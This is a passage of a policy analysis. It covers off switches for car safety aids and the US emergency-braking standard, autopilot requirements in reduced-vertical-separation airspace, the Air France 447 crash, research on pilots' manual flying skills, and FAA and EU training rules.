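For emergency braking, vehicle records provide much better evidence than people's memories. Volkswagen gave NHTSA records from more than 30,000 cars in Europe, covering over 12 million trips. Drivers switched off emergency braking on fewer than 0.005 per cent of those trips, or about 600. If a third of those drivers had switched it off just once each, in line with the Which? figure, the records would have shown about 10,000 such trips.

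Differences between makes of car may explain some of the gap, and some people who told Which? that they switched off emergency braking may only have silenced a warning. Volkswagen also had a motive to submit reassuring figures, because it wanted permission to fit an off switch in the United States. Even so, a gap this large is a reason to doubt that a third of drivers turn off emergency braking.

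### The American ban on off switches

By contrast, the May 2024 US standard for emergency braking, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, prohibits a control whose sole purpose is to turn the system off, with an exception for law enforcement. A control with another purpose, such as a towing mode, may turn off emergency braking as a side effect, and the system may shut itself down when it detects a fault.

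Carmakers asked NHTSA to reconsider, and their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, listed situations in which automatic braking could be a nuisance or a danger, including race tracks, parades, off-road driving and carrying a kayak on the roof that overhangs the windscreen. NHTSA (2024) replied that a well-designed system would detect the kayak and deactivate itself, and that its standards apply to vehicles made for public roads, even if their owners also use them elsewhere. In 2007, however, it had accepted racing as a reason to allow an off switch for stability control.

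NHTSA also rejected Volkswagen's data because roads and driving habits in Europe differ from those in America. Those differences are real, but they don't explain why Americans would switch off emergency braking far more often. If Americans behaved at all like the drivers of those Volkswagens, allowing an off switch would reduce safety very little, though it would also bring little benefit to most drivers, since so few would use it.

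The larger dispute is over the standard's requirement that cars avoid touching a test vehicle ahead at up to 100 km/h (62 mph) on every run. Carmakers feared that systems tuned to pass would brake more often for no reason. NHTSA answered that carmakers had offered no compelling evidence of this, and the standard includes two tests for false braking. In the agency's 2023 research, one car avoided contact in every lead-vehicle scenario, though not on every run of the hardest one.

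In January 2025, the Alliance asked a federal appeals court to review the standard. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), the new Trump administration froze pending regulations three days later, and in February the court agreed to put the case on hold while the Department of Transportation reviewed the rule. The case was still on hold in April 2026.

On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. Its administrator said that the technology had "not progressed as much as expected" (NHTSA, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). In preliminary tests, 2025 models had still struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in poor light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which had also opposed the off switch for stability control,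 called the delay unnecessary. The group found it especially odd when the government was speeding up the deployment of driverless cars, which also rely on automatic braking (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

NHTSA has only proposed the extension, despite the headline on its announcement, and the 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts a final rule. The agency mentions no change to the ban on off switches in the announcement.

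### What a high switch-off rate means

Road safety groups mostly see switching these systems off as a loss of protection. Which? cites European Commission figures suggesting that lane systems could prevent 20 to 30 per cent of injuries in crashes where a car leaves its lane. If 31 per cent of drivers always had the system off, and were otherwise typical, it would prevent only 14 to 21 per cent. The real loss is probably smaller, because few of those drivers are likely to have it off on every trip.

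On this view, the remedy is persuasion and training. Nearly a third of the German lorry drivers had not been taught to use their aids, and 45 per cent had relied on informal tips from colleagues. Club members who felt very familiar with lane keeping rated their satisfaction with it at 3.49 out of 5, compared with 1.80 among those who did not know it well. But people who dislike a system have little reason to get to know it, so this difference does not show that training would change their minds.

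MdynamiX wants driving schools to teach these aids, and predicts that people who learn with them will switch them off less often. That seems likely, but this training could also produce drivers who never learn to watch their speed and lane position without help. None of the three surveys tested how well people drive with the aids off.

Another explanation for the figures is that drivers find the equipment itself poor. They do not reject automation in general. The same club members who switch off lane keeping mostly leave adaptive cruise control on, and the German lorry drivers rarely switch off emergency braking. Someone who drives without one of the EU aids every day has to switch it off every day, which suggests more than passing irritation. This explanation seems the better one for lane keeping, where people complain most about how the system behaves.

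The switch-off rate is a less useful measure of accuracy for speed assistance. A high rate could mean that the warnings are often wrong, or that accurate warnings annoy drivers who intend to speed. To tell which, regulators would need to know what the car was displaying just before the driver turned the system off.

Event data recorders may provide better evidence. The General Safety Regulation also requires these, and drivers cannot switch them off. They store the state of the car's safety systems around the time of a crash. National authorities can use the data for accident research, so they could compare crashes in which an aid was on with crashes in which it was off. By July 2027 the Commission must also report on whether the aids work as intended, including the error rate of speed assistance in real driving.

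The US ban on off switches for emergency braking would remove this kind of feedback. A driver whose car brakes for no reason could complain or sell the car, but could not switch the system off and leave a record of doing so. NHTSA is now asking the public and manufacturers for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected stops.

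## Autopilot rules in high-altitude airspace and the loss of Air France 447

Drivers can switch off lane keeping on every trip, but airline pilots have less freedom to fly by hand at 35,000 feet, because aircraft at that height fly so close together that regulators expect an autopilot to hold their altitude. This arrangement is mainly meant to save fuel and fit in more flights, whereas most of the rules for cars are meant to prevent crashes.

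Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the crew lost control, killing all 228 people on board. The accident is weaker evidence than it may seem that rules requiring autopilot at high altitude erode pilots' skill.

### Flying 1,000 feet apart

Below 29,000 feet, controllers keep aircraft on instrument flights 1,000 feet apart vertically. Above that height they used to leave 2,000 feet, because altimeters work from air pressure, and the same pressure error produces a larger height error in thin air. Reduced vertical separation, which pilots call RVSM, extends the 1,000-foot spacing up to 41,000 feet. The FAA's *Reduced Vertical Separation Minimum in Domestic United States Airspace* (2003) counts six extra levels, at every even thousand from 30,000 to 40,000 feet, for a total of thirteen instead of seven. More aircraft can then fly near the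 height at which they burn least fuel, and controllers have more flexibility.

The new spacing began over the North Atlantic in March 1997. It had reached the South Atlantic, Europe and Australia by 2003, and the United States adopted it in January 2005. According to the FAA, aircraft had safely made about 10 million flights under it by the time of the 2003 rule.

Reduced vertical separation leaves a smaller margin for error. The automatic system has a tolerance of 65 feet, or 130 feet for some designs from before April 1997. The altimeters may generally be wrong by up to 200 feet. The FAA pointed out in its guidance to operators, *Authorization of Aircraft and Operators for Flight in Reduced Vertical Separation Minimum* (2016), that the pilot, the controller and the collision avoidance system cannot detect an altimeter error because they all rely on the same wrong reading.

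If two aircraft on neighbouring levels are both at these limits and err towards each other, each is 265 feet off its assigned altitude and the gap between them is 470 feet. With the old spacing, the gap would have been 1,470 feet.

The FAA's 2009 edition of the same guidance sets out the limits on height errors adopted by ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency. Fewer than 3.5 in a million errors may exceed 500 feet. Fewer than 1.7 in 100 million may fall between 950 and 1,050 feet, which would put an aircraft at its neighbour's level. A good pilot can hold a level by hand, but holding it this closely for hours, on every flight, is dull, repetitive work better suited to a machine.

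### What the texts require

Section 91.180 of the US aviation regulations bars civil aircraft from this airspace unless they meet the standards in Appendix G to Part 91. Albright, a pilot who publishes a reference site for other pilots, reproduces the text. The aircraft must have an automatic altitude control system, two independent systems for measuring altitude, and an alert that sounds when it leaves the selected altitude. The standards require this equipment to be installed but do not require the pilot to engage the automatic system.

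A few aircraft, including military aircraft and air ambulances, may enter without the equipment, and controllers then go back to 2,000 feet of separation. Some commenters asked the FAA to introduce the new spacing on only some levels or routes at first. The agency refused, partly because a phased introduction had increased controllers' workload and the potential for error in simulations.

The duty to use an automatic altitude control system comes from guidance. The FAA guidance that was current when Air France 447 crashed dated back to *Interim Guidance 91-RVSM/Change 1* (1994). A contributor to an airline pilots' forum, POPA (2007), quoted it as saying that the system "should be operative and engaged during level cruise". The FAA kept "should" when it replaced that guidance with Advisory Circular 91-85 in August 2009, less than three months after the accident, and again in the 2016 edition.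 Both editions state that the circular is not mandatory.

In the 2019 edition of the advisory circular, the FAA changed "should" to "must" and omitted from the opening paragraph the statement that the circular is not mandatory. It defined "must" as either a regulatory requirement or something a system needs to operate properly. The second meaning probably applies here, because the equipment standards in Appendix G do not require pilots to engage the autopilot. An advisory circular cannot create a new legal duty by itself.

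The change of word may not have mattered much to an airline pilot, because operators must build the circular's practices into their own procedures, according to the FAA's manual for pilots, *Operational Policy/Procedures for Reduced Vertical Separation Minimum (RVSM) in the Domestic U.S*. Appendix G also requires an airline to submit its procedures when it applies for authorization. A pilot who flew the cruise by hand for practice would probably be breaking the airline's procedures under either wording. The rules are looser for a private operator that flies only in US airspace, which no longer has to apply for authorization if its aircraft has approved equipment for broadcasting its position.

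ICAO's manual takes a similar approach to equipment. In the extracts that Albright quotes, the automatic altitude-keeping device should be operating normally when the aircraft enters the airspace. This provision covers whether the device works, not whether the pilot is using it. ICAO recommended a tolerance of 50 feet, slightly tighter than the American 65. The FAA says its own cruise procedures, which include the instruction to keep the system engaged, are consistent with the ICAO manual. European law also makes the automatic system compulsory equipment.

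The American texts did not bind Air France over the South Atlantic. Its crews probably worked under a similar instruction, since the international procedures are much alike, but the wording that applied to them would have been in the airline's own manuals.

### When the pilot may take over

Every edition of the circular allows the pilot to disengage the system when circumstances require it, and gives as examples turbulence and the need to retrim (adjust the aircraft so that it flies level without constant pressure on the controls). Other reasons could qualify, but a pilot who only wants some practice would struggle to argue that circumstances required it.

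The instruction covers only level cruise. A pilot may fly by hand while climbing or descending through the same airspace, but the FAA recommends levelling off automatically and does not want the aircraft to overshoot its new level by more than 150 feet.

If the automatic system fails, the crew tells the controller "Unable RVSM due equipment" and normally asks to leave the airspace. The controller then provides 2,000 feet of vertical separation or an appropriate horizontal distance. Crews make a similar call when turbulence pushes them about 200 feet or more off their assigned altitude. On some older aircraft, the autopilot gets its altitude data from a single computer. If that computer fails, the FAA requires the crew to fly by hand until they complete the contingency procedures with air traffic control.

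Section 91.3 of the US regulations also gives the captain, as pilot in command, final authority over the operation of the aircraft. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the captain may depart from any rule in Part 91 as far as the emergency requires, and must send the FAA a written report if asked. This power covers the rules on reduced separation, which are in Part 91.

Pilots therefore have a strong right to override, and these rules would not stop a crew from disconnecting the autopilot to save the aircraft. The weakness, which worried Bainbridge, is that a pilot who follows the guidance flies the cruise by hand mostly in rough air or after something has broken, and rarely on a calm day, when it would be easier to learn.

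### The last minutes of Air France 447

The fullest account of the accident is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency. The aircraft, an Airbus A330, was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet on an overnight flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 12 crew and 216 passengers.

At about 2:02 Universal Time, the captain left the cockpit to rest. The co-pilot in the right-hand seat was flying. He was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours, while the co-pilot on his left was 37 and had 6,547. At 2:08 they turned about 12 degrees left, probably to avoid weather on the radar, and slowed slightly because they expected turbulence.

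At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. Ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, forward-facing tubes used to measure airspeed, and the computers had detected that the readings no longer agreed. One airspeed display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The flight controls also switched to "alternate law", a mode in which the computers no longer prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft.

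The aircraft was still flying normally and would have stayed close to level with only moderate corrections to keep the wings from tilting. Instead, the pilot flying moved his sidestick rapidly from side to side, nearly to its limits, and pulled back. Within ten seconds the nose was 11 degrees up, and the aircraft was soon climbing at up to 7,000 feet per minute.

At Mach 0.8, the aircraft was flying at roughly 240 metres per second. Ignoring drag and engine thrust, climbing 3,000 feet would have slowed it by about 40 metres per second. The actual loss was greater because the engines were producing less thrust than level flight needed.

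The pilot not flying said at 2:10:16 that they had lost the speeds, but neither pilot started the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The pilot not flying noticed the climb and told the pilot flying several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough to stop climbing. By 2:10:36 the left speed display was working again, after being wrong for 29 seconds.

The stall warning, which had already sounded briefly, began to sound continuously at 2:10:51. A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, becomes so steep that the airflow breaks away from it. Pilots recover by lowering the nose, but the pilot flying applied full thrust and kept pulling back on the stick. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall.

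When the captain returned at about 2:11:42, the aircraft was dropping through 35,000 feet at some 10,000 feet per minute, with its nose still up and its angle of attack above 40 degrees. The stall warning stopped at around the same moment, after 54 seconds, because the measured speeds had fallen so low that the system rejected its readings as invalid. When the pilot flying later pushed the nose down, the speeds became valid and the warning started again. A pilot could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was the mistake.

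None of the three pilots identified the stall. The recordings end at 2:14:28, when the aircraft hit the sea, 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

The BEA could only suggest reasons why the pilot flying kept pulling back. He may have thought the aircraft was going too fast, since the maximum speed on his display was only about ten knots above cruising speed, while the minimum was thirty knots below it and barely visible. The crossbars that guide the pilot's steering kept disappearing from the display and reappearing, and at times they indicated that he should raise the nose. He may also have shared the common belief that this aircraft could not stall.

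### What the investigators found about training

The investigators found a gap in the pilots' training, which they linked partly to "the non-existence of manual flying at high altitude". The two co-pilots had practised stalls only in their basic training and in one or two simulator sessions when they qualified on the smaller Airbus A320. Those sessions were at about 10,000 feet, and the trainees knew the stall warning was coming. At cruising height, the margin between the normal angle of attack and the one that sets off the warning is much smaller.

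This looks more like a skill never acquired than one that decayed. The captain had joined Air Inter as a co-pilot in 1988, nine years before reduced separation began anywhere, and his training for an earlier Airbus had included a simulated stall at 33,000 feet. He did not recognise the stall either, but he arrived more than a minute and a half into the emergency, when two alarms were sounding and his colleagues could not explain what had happened.

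All three pilots had practised handling unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the 2008–09 training season. But crews knew the scenario beforehand, and the simulated failure could be as simple as two readings that disagreed. The real failure produced a rapid succession of messages, none of which indicated that the speed readings were at fault. The BEA also doubted that a simulator could reproduce the shock of an unexpected failure.

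Handling was only part of the problem. Air France's manual devoted 38 pages to the physics of flight at high altitude, and the investigators took the climb as a sign that the crew had not absorbed this material. A pilot who understood how quickly a climb uses up speed would have known to descend. The two co-pilots also stopped telling each other what they were trying to do. The captain had not formally named a deputy, and the less experienced co-pilot was implicitly in charge.

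In earlier incidents, pilots who lost their speed readings in cruise had, like the crew of Air France 447, tended to dismiss brief stall warnings as false. The BEA therefore expected that other crews could react as this one did to the first short warnings, but it did not extend that judgement to the long one.

The investigators made 41 recommendations, on subjects ranging from flight recorders to the relief of the captain. They asked European regulators to require regular exercises in manual handling, including stalls at high altitude. They also thought that showing pilots the angle of attack would help them understand a stall warning. The BEA does not assign blame. It left that to the French courts, which reached convictions in 2026.

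### Whether the rule kept pilots from practising

The BEA does not mention reduced separation in its summary of the causes. In discussing training, it notes that pilots did not fly by hand at high altitude, but does not explain why. The autopilot rule is one possible reason.

The argument for blaming the autopilot rule starts with how long-haul pilots spend their time. In the six months before the accident, the pilot flying had logged 368 hours and made 16 landings, or one every 23 hours. Nearly all the rest of his flying time was cruise. If pilots may not fly the cruise by hand, most of those hours do nothing for their manual skill. He had also begun flying airliners in 2004, after the new vertical spacing had reached Europe, so he had probably always worked under an instruction to keep the autopilot engaged in cruise.

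Pilots were using autopilots in cruise long before 1997. Even the Boeing 707 and the DC-8, designed in the 1950s, had autopilots that could hold an altitude. Some of these needed modification to meet the new standards, and the FAA had to write special guidance for such aircraft. Holding an airliner level by hand all night is tiring and has no obvious benefit for the airline. Even without the rule, the crew of Air France 447 would very probably have had the autopilot on at 2:10. They were also flying at an altitude that aircraft could use under the old spacing.

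The rule also allows some manual flying at high altitude. If Air France's instruction resembled the American one, its pilots could have flown by hand while climbing from 29,000 feet to their cruising level. But the investigators described manual flying at high altitude as non-existent. If that included the climb, habit, airline policy or convenience must explain at least part of the lack of practice.

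It is also doubtful that ordinary practice would have helped much. Normally the A330's computers prevent a stall, so a pilot could fly it by hand for years without experiencing one. In alternate law the sidestick also controls roll differently from usual, although the response to pulling or pushing is nearly the same. Hand-flying in cruise might well have taught the pilot flying to make the small, gentle movements that the first few seconds required, but it would not have taught him to recognise a stall or make sense of the alarms.

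The equipment rules for reduced separation also require an alert when an aircraft leaves its selected altitude. On Air France 447, the alert tone was on for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning began, and the BEA thought it might have kept the crew from noticing that warning. However, airliners had altitude alerts before reduced separation was introduced, and the crew could have silenced this one by pressing a button.

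The evidence suggests that the rule had at most a small effect on these pilots' skill. The accident is strong evidence that a crew can be unprepared to take over from the autopilot at high altitude, but it provides little evidence about whether the law or the spread of autopilots was the cause.

Old flight data could provide a better test, because flight recorders can show when the autopilot is engaged and regions adopted reduced separation at different times. An airline that had kept its records could count the minutes its crews flew by hand above 29,000 feet before and after the change, and compare them with crews on routes where the spacing had stayed the same. If crews were already flying close to zero minutes by hand at those altitudes before the change, the rule could have reduced their practice only slightly.

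## How much flying skill pilots lose, and the rules that restore practice

The two co-pilots of Air France 447 had never practised a stall at cruising height, but one crew is too few to judge airline pilots in general. Researchers have tested how well pilots fly without automation by switching it off in simulators. Most pilots could still control the aircraft by hand, though those who had done little hand flying lately were less precise. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of where they were and working out which instrument had failed.

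US regulators have advised airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, and they require pilots to practise certain manoeuvres in a simulator. Nobody appears to have measured whether either step has improved pilots' skill.

### Which skills survive

In a 1971 experiment, researchers trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, doing mental calculations and picturing the aircraft's position. Airline pilots today, unlike those in the experiment, fly constantly, but they spend most of that time monitoring the autopilot.

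In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines in a NASA simulator. The volunteers averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. All of them said they had practised flying on basic instruments a good deal when they first trained, so any weakness was more likely to be a skill they had lost than one they had never learned.

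To test hand control, the researchers had the pilots fly a programmed route with the autopilot on, by hand with the flight director (which shows them how to steer), and by hand with only the basic instruments. Eleven of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off to stay in practice, but only two said they ever turned off the flight director as well.

During the arrival, pilots strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude on 1 of 48 occasions with the autopilot and on 5 of 48 in each of the hand-flown conditions. The difference was not statistically significant. They did worst when abandoning the landing and climbing away. In one of the hand-flown conditions, they missed 12 of 32 speed targets by more than 10 knots. Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots' hand-flying skills were rusty but mostly intact.

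The researchers then took away the flight management computer, which normally follows the route from one waypoint to the next, and asked the pilots to navigate by radio beacon. All but one could still tune the beacon, but only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and climb without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point for abandoning the landing by two nautical miles or more, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Four read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. The pilots remembered how to work the equipment but had stopped checking where they were and what came next.

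Finally, the researchers disabled the system that normally announces instrument faults and then introduced some. When the pilot's altimeter lagged, 12 of the 16 pilots followed it until they were more than 300 feet off their altitude, although another altimeter was correct. When every airspeed display was wrong, all but one of the pilots trusted the false speeds until the stall warning went off. Fourteen then lowered the nose, as the crew of Air France 447 needed to do, but half of the pilots set off the warning between 4 and 13 times.

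The test was harder than most real flights. A second pilot would normally point out problems and suggest solutions, but this one was working with the researchers and had instructions to do neither.

Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings. The researchers think that pilots may keep these skills by actively monitoring the automation, and lose them if they let it run unattended. That is plausible, but the study had 16 pilots and no earlier measurements, so the weaker navigators may have been less attentive to begin with.

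### Whether recent practice matters

Counting large errors can miss smaller differences in how well pilots handle the controls. In *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) looked for these differences in 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fare airline. They flew a simulated approach in a crosswind, with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or automatic thrust. They had to follow the instrument landing system's radio beams, which mark the path to the runway, and then climb away because cloud hid it.

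Examiners judged 22 per cent of the pilots to be tolerable but weak. Ebbatson also analysed recordings from about 50 of the flights. Pilots who had flown more manual approaches in the previous month held their speed more steadily and generally moved the controls less. The number of recent approaches accounted for about a fifth of the variation in how steadily pilots held their speed. Total flying hours made no detectable difference. Pilots who had spent years flying older, less automated aircraft used the controls somewhat more gently but did not follow the flight path more accurately.

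Ebbatson compared recent practice with more than 70 measures of performance and found twelve statistically significant links, when about four would be expected by chance. The link is probably real, but the study does not show that practice caused the better flying. Pilots have some choice about when to fly by hand, and better pilots may choose to do it more often. The pilots in the study had just passed their annual check, which probably narrowed the range of ability in the sample.

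Skilled pilots may also be more willing to volunteer for an experiment. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) largely avoided this problem because a European airline scheduled randomly chosen pilots to take part. The study compared 27 long-haul captains, who had averaged 3.4 landings in the previous month, with 30 short-haul first officers, who had averaged 16.6. In the simulator, the autopilot failed before the approach, and the pilots had to land by hand.

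Seven of the captains and two of the first officers exceeded the limits that pilots must stay within to keep their licences. The captains' typical error was more than twice as large as the first officers'. But the captains were on average 20 years older, had left flight school 20 years earlier, and flew an aircraft more than four times as heavy. Their last two simulator sessions had focused on command decisions, whereas the first officers had reportedly practised manual flying. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap.

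*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) used a better design, testing 126 randomly selected pilots in four groups: captains and first officers from both long-haul and short-haul fleets. Fleet type predicted accuracy better than any other factor examined, and the long-haul pilots did worse. Recent practice was also a better predictor than total experience or time since flight school. Rank alone therefore cannot explain the earlier result, although long-haul pilots also tend to fly larger aircraft and land less often.

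### What caused the decline

The experiment is fairly strong evidence that pilots who practise less fly less accurately, but weaker evidence about how much of the lost practice is due to automation. The subtitle of Haslbeck and Hoermann's paper attributes the erosion of these skills to automation, but short-haul pilots use autopilots too, and long-haul pilots get less practice at landing partly because each flight is so long.

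Haslbeck and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment by Veillette that tested the role of automation more directly. It compared the manual flying of airline pilots with different levels of exposure to automation, and pilots used to automation deviated further from the ideal path. The pilots had not been assigned to their aircraft at random, so the difference may have had other causes.

Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres without automation. On a five-point scale where 4 met the FAA's standard, their average scores ranged from 2.4 for holding patterns to 3.2 for take-offs, even though 80 per cent of the pilots said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet. These scores may reflect a severe decline, but they don't measure it, because nobody had tested the same pilots years earlier. Some may always have been weak at these manoeuvres,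 or have met the standard only when they were preparing for a test.

The studies' findings conflict less than their headlines suggest, because they used different measures. Casner and colleagues counted a pilot as off course only after a large deviation, while Ebbatson measured how smoothly pilots flew. A pilot who loses precision for lack of practice can still land safely on an ordinary day, but that loss could matter a good deal with an engine out or a false speed reading.

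These experiments mostly studied pilots who learned to fly by hand and then practised less. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for future pilots if flight schools spend less time on basic handling. McKenney writes in *Maintaining basic skills while managing change* that pilots now consider certain skills they once thought of as typical to be "basic or reversionary", meaning something to fall back on. If instructors come to share that view, recruits may never fly by hand as well as the pilots in these studies once did.

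None of the experiments compares pilots who must use the autopilot in cruise with pilots who may choose whether to use it, so they cannot show how much skill pilots have lost because of the law. They also consist mostly of approaches and landings, which the rule for high-altitude airspace does not cover.

### From advice to required manoeuvres

In January 2013 the FAA issued a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations*, after an analysis of flight data found an increase in manual handling errors. It encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when the workload was low and the aircraft was outside the high-altitude airspace where planes are separated vertically by 1,000 feet. The alert set no number of hours or flights, and airlines did not have to follow it. Long-haul pilots cruise in that airspace, so the advice left them little more than the beginning and end of each flight for practice.

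In November 2013, the FAA made some practice compulsory with a rule published in the Federal Register as *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013). The rule drew on recommendations from accident investigators and on a law Congress passed in 2010. Under 14 CFR 121.423, airlines must give pilots "extended envelope training", which covers flight near or beyond the limits of normal operation. Pilots must do this training in an advanced full flight simulator for each type of aircraft they fly (eCFR, *Pilots*).

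LegalFix's *Pilot*, a copy of the section, lists five exercises:

- flying slowly by hand
- coping by hand with a loss of reliable airspeed
- flying an instrument departure and arrival by hand
- recovering from an upset, an unsafe condition that may lead to loss of control
- recovering from a bounced landing

In the slow-flight exercise, pilots learn how the aircraft handles just above the speed that triggers the stall warning. In the airspeed exercise, they practice responding to the kind of failure that began the emergency on Air France 447. The wider training rules also require pilots to practice preventing and recovering from stalls. Airlines had until March 2019 to comply, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) gave pilots already flying for them another 12 months to complete their first recurrent session.

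The rule requires pilots to practise some situations they might otherwise never meet. But it specifies exercises rather than hours of manual flying, and none of the practice happens on ordinary flights.

In April 2013 EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, also recommended that airlines find opportunities for manual flying. European airlines have had to train their pilots in upset prevention and recovery since 2016. Since December 2019, Regulation (EU) 2018/1974 has also required new pilots to complete at least three hours of upset training in a real aeroplane before they train on their first multi-pilot airliner. This one-off course should help pilots acquire the skill, but it will not keep them in practice for the rest of their careers.

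### What the auditors found

In *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), the US Department of Transportation's inspector general examined how well the American measures were working. Auditors visited nine randomly selected airlines, only two of which analysed data on how much their pilots used the autopilot in daily operations. FAA officials estimated that automation was in use 90 per cent of the time, but there was no industry-wide analysis to check this against. Three years after the safety alert, the FAA did not know whether airlines had given pilots more opportunities to fly manually.

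Two of the nine airlines discouraged manual flying under normal conditions. One told pilots to use the highest level of automation and restricted hand-flying to "low-threat" environments, which sounds much like the FAA's own advice. But its senior managers told the auditors that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments, so those pilots might have had almost no chance to do the hand-flying the policy allowed.

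The FAA did not impose a general duty to use automation, so these limits came largely from the airlines. But the agency was expanding the use of precise routes that rely on automated systems. Seven of the ten busiest US airports significantly increased their use of such arrival routes between 2010 and 2013. The auditors expected pilots to have even fewer chances to fly manually. Pilots today may well have less practice than those in the experiments, the most recent of which is now ten years old.

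Training did not necessarily make up for this. None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programmes stated how much time pilots had to spend flying by hand. A pilot who conducted evaluations for the FAA said that most candidates turned on the autopilot as soon as they could, to reduce the risk of a mistake. A candidate might therefore pass without showing much about how well they flew by hand.

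The inspector general recommended that the FAA develop standards for judging whether pilots got enough training in manual flying. The FAA agreed and pointed to the exercises in its 2013 rule. The inspector general left the recommendation unresolved because the agency had not explained how it knew those exercises would be enough.

### The 2022 guidance

In November 2022 the FAA issued much more detailed advice in an advisory circular, *Flightpath Management*. It warned that airline policies requiring too much automation might harm pilots' skills. It recommended that airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand, including the whole departure and arrival at least periodically, and potentially the entire flight. Hand-flying an entire long-haul flight would be hard, since the circular also tells pilots to use the autopilot where airspace procedures require it.

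The captain decides whether conditions are suitable for flying by hand, based on factors such as weather, traffic and the crew's experience. Airlines should also make sure relief pilots on long flights get regular time at the controls. The FAA wants some simulator exercises to come as a surprise, because pilots can rehearse the standard ones. One suggestion is to have the pilot fly the last 20 miles to the runway by hand, without the flight director, automatic thrust or help from air traffic control.

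The FAA circular advises against quotas for manual flying, such as ten hours a month, unless validated scientific evidence supports them. The experiments do not provide it. Ebbatson found that pilots who had flown more manual approaches controlled their speed more steadily, but nobody has established how many approaches a pilot needs, or whether the same number would suit a novice and a veteran. The FAA's caution is reasonable, but without a minimum, an airline can endorse manual flying in its manuals while its pilots do very little of it.

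| Measure | Legal force | What it asks for | Where pilots practise |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA safety alert, 2013 | Advice | Chances to fly by hand, with no set amount | Ordinary flights and simulator |
| US extended envelope training, 2013 | Compulsory from 2019 | Listed manoeuvres | Simulator |
| EU upset training at airlines, 2016 | Compulsory | Upset prevention and recovery | Mainly simulator |
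| EU upset course for new pilots, 2019 | Compulsory | At least three hours of flying | Real aeroplane without passengers |
| FAA circular, 2022 | Advice | Regular hand-flying, with no quota unless evidence supports it | Ordinary flights and simulator |

No published study seems to have compared pilots' skill before and after any of these measures. An airline could test the advice on manual flying fairly easily by asking some randomly chosen crews to fly more approaches by hand for six months, then comparing their simulator performance with that of their colleagues. The compulsory training is harder to evaluate because every airline pilot now has to take it.

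### Practising with passengers on board

Supporters of manual flying on ordinary flights argue that simulator sessions are too rare and too predictable. In a 2013 NASA study cited by the inspector general, pilots' responses to emergencies practised in scripted training did not carry over well to less predictable conditions. Haslbeck and colleagues tested long-haul captains and short-haul first officers who all had four simulator sessions a year, and the captains flew less accurately. That suggests four sessions could not make up for the captains' few landings, although their recent sessions had not concentrated on manual flying.

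Others see little sense in switching off equipment that helps keep passengers safe. The inspector general says automation has contributed significantly to aviation safety, and it leaves pilots more time to deal with weather, traffic and anything that goes wrong. Pilots told Ebbatson that manual flying was a "catch 22", because turning the automation off gave them more work and risked taking them outside the airline's limits, while leaving it on risked eroding their skill.

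Ebbatson describes an accident that supports both using the autopilot and practising without it. The crew of an Airbus A321 returning to East Midlands airport in England chose to fly the approach by hand because the weather was fairly good. They had not selected the right mode on the flight director, so it did not prompt them to descend and the aircraft was slightly too high. They noticed in time to recover, but the pilot let the speed fall too far, landed heavily and struck the tail on the runway. Investigators considered inadequate manual flying skill a significant factor. Using the autopilot might have prevented the accident, but the pilot would still have been unprepared to fly by hand if the autopilot failed.

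The general safety record cannot settle whether pilots should sometimes fly by hand on ordinary flights, because automation may have prevented many accidents even if an occasional hand-flown arrival in good weather adds very little risk. The answer depends on how much that practice reduces the danger when automation fails, and whether simulator practice would work as well. Nobody has good figures for either. The case for some practice on ordinary flights seems stronger for landings, where recent experience appears to matter, than for hours of level cruise.

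Pilots may be able to practise the skills that had decayed most in the NASA experiment without turning the autopilot off. While it flies, they can work out their position from the chart, predict the next turn and compare the instruments. Casner and colleagues also suggest practising these skills on computer-based simulators. They are less sure that pilots can become better at monitoring, given the limits on attention that Bainbridge described.

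## Collision warnings that pilots must obey over the controller

A collision warning is one of the few events that require an airline pilot to switch off the autopilot and fly by hand. Flying the manoeuvre takes skill, but pilots have very little to decide because they must obey the warning even when it contradicts the controller.

The warnings come from TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, trace the American mandate to a 1986 collision near Cerritos, California, after which Congress told the FAA to require such a system. ICAO required large turbine aircraft worldwide to carry one from January 2003. Two years later it extended the requirement to aircraft with more than 19 passenger seats or a take-off weight above 5,700 kg.

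### How the system chooses a manoeuvre

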